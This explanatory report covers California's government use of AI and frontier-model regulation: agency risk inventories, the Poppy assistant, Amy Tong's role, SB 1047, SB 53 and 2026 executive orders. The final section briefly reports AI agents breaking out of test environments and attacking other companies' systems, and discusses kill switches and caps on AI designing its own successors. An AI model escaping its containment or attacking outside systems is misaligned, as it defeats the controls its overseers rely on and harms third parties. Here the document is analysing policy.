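| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Score prisoners' needs and guide their rehabilitation plans |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predict a felony arrest within three years of release |
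| Parole violation tracking system | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommend sanctions and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flag possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Estimate whether a student used GenAI to write an assignment |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Rank unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

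The department also listed a GenAI tool being developed to check whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned university trial that screened job applications. None of the six systems in use appears to be generative, so the state's GenAI rules would not have covered its most consequential automated decisions.

Human control over these tools varies. Staff can override a COMPAS recommendation, but the corrections department cannot change an automated Static Risk Assessment score. A prisoner who thinks the score is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The highest score excludes a person from community reentry programs. Tong's assurance of "a human in the loop at every step" was about the GenAI pilots, and the state had no equivalent rule for this older system.

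The second inventory is more useful than the first, but its method is still weak. The department interviewed the agencies that reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew their entries. It describes no similar interviews with agencies that reported nothing, so the follow-up was better at removing systems from the list than at finding missing ones. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who study technology and civil rights, made a related complaint in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law* (2026). When they requested the data behind the first inventory, they received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They also named two health and social care systems that were still missing in 2026.

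Both Caltrans pilots were among the entries withdrawn. Caltrans first reported them as high risk, then decided that they informed broad research and did not materially affect any individual. That is a reasonable reading of the law. Under it, Porat's question about whom the traffic model serves falls outside the inventory, because the law covers decisions about particular people.

### Poppy

The largest step toward everyday use was Poppy, a GenAI assistant that the California Department of Technology built for state employees. The pilot began on September 29, 2025, according to the department's *Powering business transformation in state government*. Employees use Poppy to summarize policies, draft routine letters and fill in forms. As of December 2025, they could choose from 11 models from several companies. Poppy partly addressed the Little Hoover Commission's criticism a year earlier that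 the state was too cautious about general-purpose tools.

Poppy runs on the state's network and, during the pilot, drew only on official state websites. Officials told StateScoop that if an employee enters a Social Security number, Poppy refuses the request or removes the number (*Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant*). It also declines personal questions about individuals. By February 2026 it had more than 2,600 users in 66 departments. Porat said many of them asked questions better suited to a search engine, and that the state would have to work on expectations and training, the two things Tong had told the counties to start with.

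The California Department of Technology opened Poppy to all departments on July 1, 2026. According to the launch notice, *Poppy* (2026), the department promised that no company would train models on state data and allowed Poppy to use the open internet when an employee asks. These safeguards mostly protect data. Relying on state websites should reduce false answers, but employees still have to check Poppy's answers.

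Poppy also shows how the state could move faster. In its $1 million budget request, *Poppy* (2026), the California Department of Technology rated the assistant a moderate risk and exempted it from the full approval process for technology projects, reasoning that it cost less than $5 million and was not a standalone GenAI project. The rating is open to question because, under the department's own form, any tool that processes confidential data is high risk, and the request presents Poppy as a way to safeguard "sensitive and confidential state data". A moderate rating makes sense only if employees keep such data out of Poppy.

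It is hard to tell how much of this was Tong's work. The governor's office quoted other officials when it announced the pilot contracts in April 2025 and when it presented Poppy in December.

### Tong's departure and the March 2026 order

Tong left state government on January 31, 2026, after 31 years. StateScoop reported that she called leaving "a difficult decision" on LinkedIn and said she was not retiring. She joined Ballard Partners that June.

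On March 30, two months after she left, Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on AI purchasing. He gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications that would require vendors to explain their policies to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest" in *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026). The order does not change existing contracts, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

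The state expanded access without waiting for the recommendations. On June 29, a month before they were due, Newsom's office announced a deal that gives state and local agencies Claude at half price (Maxwell, 2026, *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*). A similar agreement for ChatGPT followed on December 4, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*.

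## SB 1047, later laws and Tong's 2026 call for federal rules

Tong's guidelines, pilots and training courses applied to state departments' use of AI. They did not limit the models that companies built or sold to anyone else. Such limits were up to the legislature and the governor, who disagreed in 2024 over SB 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

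### Wiener and Tong at the same hearing

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, attended the February 2024 hearing where Tong testified. According to the CalMatters transcript, he warned against being "alarmist" or "denialist" and said the state had to "get ahead of the risks". He said lawmakers had waited ten years on privacy and social media, and by then it was too late to deal with the harm. He did not mention his bill by name.

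Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, agreed with Wiener's aim but wanted better information first. He called the evidence that chatbots could help people make biological weapons "paper thin". He proposed "adverse event reporting", under which companies would tell the government when something went wrong. Ho opposed licensing, which he thought would favor the few companies able to get a license. He also feared that compliance costs would keep academics from testing models for weaknesses. Wiener replied that he was also thinking of the far more powerful models that would exist in one, two or five years.

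Tong spoke on a later panel and did not discuss this exchange. She referred to the risks only in general terms, as problems the state had to address so that Californians would benefit from GenAI. She wanted to "learn by doing", while Wiener wanted rules in place before the dangerous models arrived.

Those positions are compatible because the state has more control over the tools it uses than over the models companies release. It can test a call center tool on public data and drop it if it fails, but it can't do the same with a model that a company releases worldwide. If people can download the model, the company can't take it back either. Wiener and Tong both also worried that rules would go out of date. He wanted agencies that could adapt faster than the legislature, and she promised to keep updating her policies.

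### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 changed several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 18 version, including amendments the committee was about to make. That version would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as any model then in existence had used, and cost over $100 million in computing power. It would also have covered new models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

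SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The bill also counted harm on that scale from a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious or violent felony.

Developers would have had these main duties:

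- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
- After release, they had to certify every year that they were complying. They had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it.
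- From 2028, they needed a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by the state.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. This spared open-source developers a duty they could not have fulfilled, but the requirement offered little protection once a dangerous model was freely available. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train a covered model and to be able to cut off their computing power.

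The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Courts could have ordered a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### A regulator inside GovOps

The June version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside GovOps, Tong's agency, to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors, publish anonymized safety reports and advise the attorney general on violations. The committee put the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, also in GovOps. From 2027 the division could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million threshold.

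Lawmakers dropped the division in August but kept a board in GovOps. In a version that LegiPlex summarized, the board had to approve regulations before they took effect. GovOps would also have hosted a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The June version had assigned CalCompute to the Department of Technology.

The arrangement was somewhat awkward because GovOps would have both helped the state buy tools that run on frontier companies' models and housed the body that oversaw those companies.

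### The case for the bill, the case against and the veto

The committee's staff supported the bill and thought its duties were modest, since it applied only to very expensive models and developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. They also quoted an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If so, voluntary promises are least reliable when safety is expensive. Supporters also argued that a government that waits for concrete harm will act too late. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, which the Senate had passed 32 to 1.

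The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The committee's staff denied critics' claims that it created a licensing system, imposed exorbitant costs on startups or put a permanent kill switch in open-source models. Ho had raised concerns about licensing and compliance costs in February, though he was talking about regulation in general. The denial about licensing is only partly convincing because, although developers would not have needed the state's permission to train a model, from 2028 they could not have released one without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

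Staff doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of models that other people fine-tuned. The original developer would have remained responsible for these versions up to a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. But a model's behavior can begin to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, while leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many. An outsider could therefore make a safe model dangerous while staying far below the limit. To address this, the committee let the division adjust the limit later.

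Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that regulation should be based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of an AI system, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. He also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

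The objection about smaller models is the stronger one. Cost and computing power are only rough signs of danger, and the committee's staff expected that the thresholds might need to change. The objection about basic functions is weaker because the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm, and a developer cannot know before release that customers will use a powerful general-purpose model only for basic tasks.

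The sources consulted contain no statement by Tong on SB 1047. Cabinet secretaries rarely take public positions on a bill before the governor does, so her silence in 2024 does not indicate whether she supported or opposed it. Newsom's veto is not evidence of her view either.

### SB 896 and SB 53

Newsom signed SB 896 on the day of the veto. Senator Bill Dodd, who wrote the bill, had co-chaired the February hearing. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats that GenAI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier model companies on energy, and Newsom told it to study water next, then communications, according to the Governor of California (2024).

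SB 896 also mandated updates to the November 2023 risk report. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires the Department of Technology to revise the report "as needed" to respond to significant developments, under the guidance of GovOps and two other bodies. That wording lets officials decide when an update is due. The law gave Tong's agency a continuing role in describing the risks of GenAI, but these provisions put no safety duties on the companies that build it.

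Those duties came with Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. That June, his office had published a report on frontier AI that he had commissioned from outside experts (Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they handle specified high-risk situations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

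SB 53 is closer to Ho's advice than SB 1047 was. It gives the government and the public information about risks, but leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. Its main weakness is that a company can comply by following a lax framework.

GovOps's main task under SB 53 is to host the consortium that plans CalCompute, not to regulate frontier models. CalCompute is meant to widen access to the computing power that AI research needs, which was one of the remedies Ho had recommended in February 2024. A report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the deadline but no filed report. Tong had left GovOps by the time Newsom signed SB 53.

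In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It exempted some subjects, including state governments' own use of AI, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. The order therefore largely spared the pilots and purchasing rules that Tong had overseen, but laws regulating AI developers, such as SB 53, remained at risk. KQED also reported that legal challenges were likely because only Congress has the authority to override state laws.

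### Tong's interview as a lobbying firm's partner

Tong joined the lobbying firm Ballard Partners as a partner on June 1, 2026, to lead its new AI and emerging technology practice from Sacramento. The firm has "significant ties to the White House", according to Industry Insider — California's *Former State CIO Tong to Join Ballard Partners, Run AI Practice*. In her statement in the firm's announcement (Ballard Partners, 2026), Tong talked about bridging "cutting-edge innovation and strategic public policy" and getting results for clients, but did not mention risk.

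She was more forthcoming in an interview for StateScoop's *Former California technology leader Amy Tong to lead new AI working group*. Because AI is changing so fast, she said, the country has to "curb the development of AI", though without going so far as to stifle innovation. She wanted people to focus on "actual application of AI" and talk less about developing it. She was proud of what California and other states had done to regulate AI, but hoped to get the federal government to act so that the country would not have fragmented state rules.

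It is unclear from the interview what Tong meant by "curb the development of AI", since she did not say what she would limit or how. Taken literally, the phrase means limiting how fast companies advance or how capable their models become, which goes beyond anything SB 53 requires. But she also spoke of a "responsible growth environment for AI", and her remark about application suggests a milder reading, in which governments and companies put more effort into using existing tools well and less into racing to build new ones. That reading is closer to the work she had done for the state.

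Tong's call for federal rules is consistent with curbing AI development only if those rules are strict. A strict federal law would hold developers nationwide to one set of duties. A lenient one that replaced state laws would also end the patchwork of state rules, but it could remove SB 53's duties and leave developers with fewer restrictions than before. Tong did not say whether states should be allowed to go further than a federal law. She defended California for acting when there was no federal regulation, so she did not oppose state laws in general.

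Her "very balanced approach" resembles the "middle ground" of her 2023 statements, and she still preferred to talk about how people use AI. Her wish to restrain AI's development and her emphasis on national rules were new, but neither contradicted what she had said in office.

Tong's new job at a lobbying firm with ties to the White House is a reason for caution about her call for federal rules. The firm can expect business from clients who want to influence federal AI policy, and many companies would prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But she named no client, and wanting to curb development would be an odd way to please AI companies. She was also freer to speak for herself than she had been in Newsom's cabinet. She kept one state role, a seat on the Racial Equity Commission, to which she had been appointed in February.

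### The return of the kill switch

Newsom revived parts of SB 1047 three months later, in an executive order he signed on September 18. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in the preceding weeks, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The order gave GovOps and the Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. He asked them about outside evaluation of AI systems, independent checks of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, wider incident reporting, and a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

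Newsom had just signed two related laws. According to Senator McNerney's office, SB 813 creates a voluntary system, directed by GovOps, in which independent organizations assess AI for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Tong was not among the advisers Newsom chose for the new recommendations, who were the technology executive Jason Goldman and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced them on September 23.

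GovOps' recommendations came out on November 18. They go further than SB 1047 in several respects, judging by the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | GovOps proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above the computing and cost thresholds | Large frontier developers | All AI companies, under baseline standards set by the state |
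| Outside checks | Audits from 2028 | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control; courts could order it after harm or an imminent threat | None required | Companies need verified shutdown protocols; the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days | More kinds of incident |
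| AI that designs its own successor without human input | No specific limit | No specific limit | State power to cap its development and use |

These proposals would apply to more than the largest models, as Newsom had wanted when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. But if the baseline standards for every AI company are demanding, they could burden ordinary, low-risk products, which was his other objection to the bill. Newsom could fairly answer that the evidence had changed, since the committee had described SB 1047 as covering models "not yet known to exist" and by September 2026 real systems had escaped their tests. Politics may also have played a part. Kuang described Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028, and his office contrasted the plan with Trump's approach.

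The proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also urged Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, so Newsom took a position on a question that Tong had left open in June.

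The sources consulted contain no comment by Tong on the September order or the November proposals. Her successor at GovOps, Nick Maduros, said the state does not have to choose between safety and innovation because they are "two sides of the same coin". Tong had described more of a trade-off in June, warning that curbing AI too much would stifle innovation.
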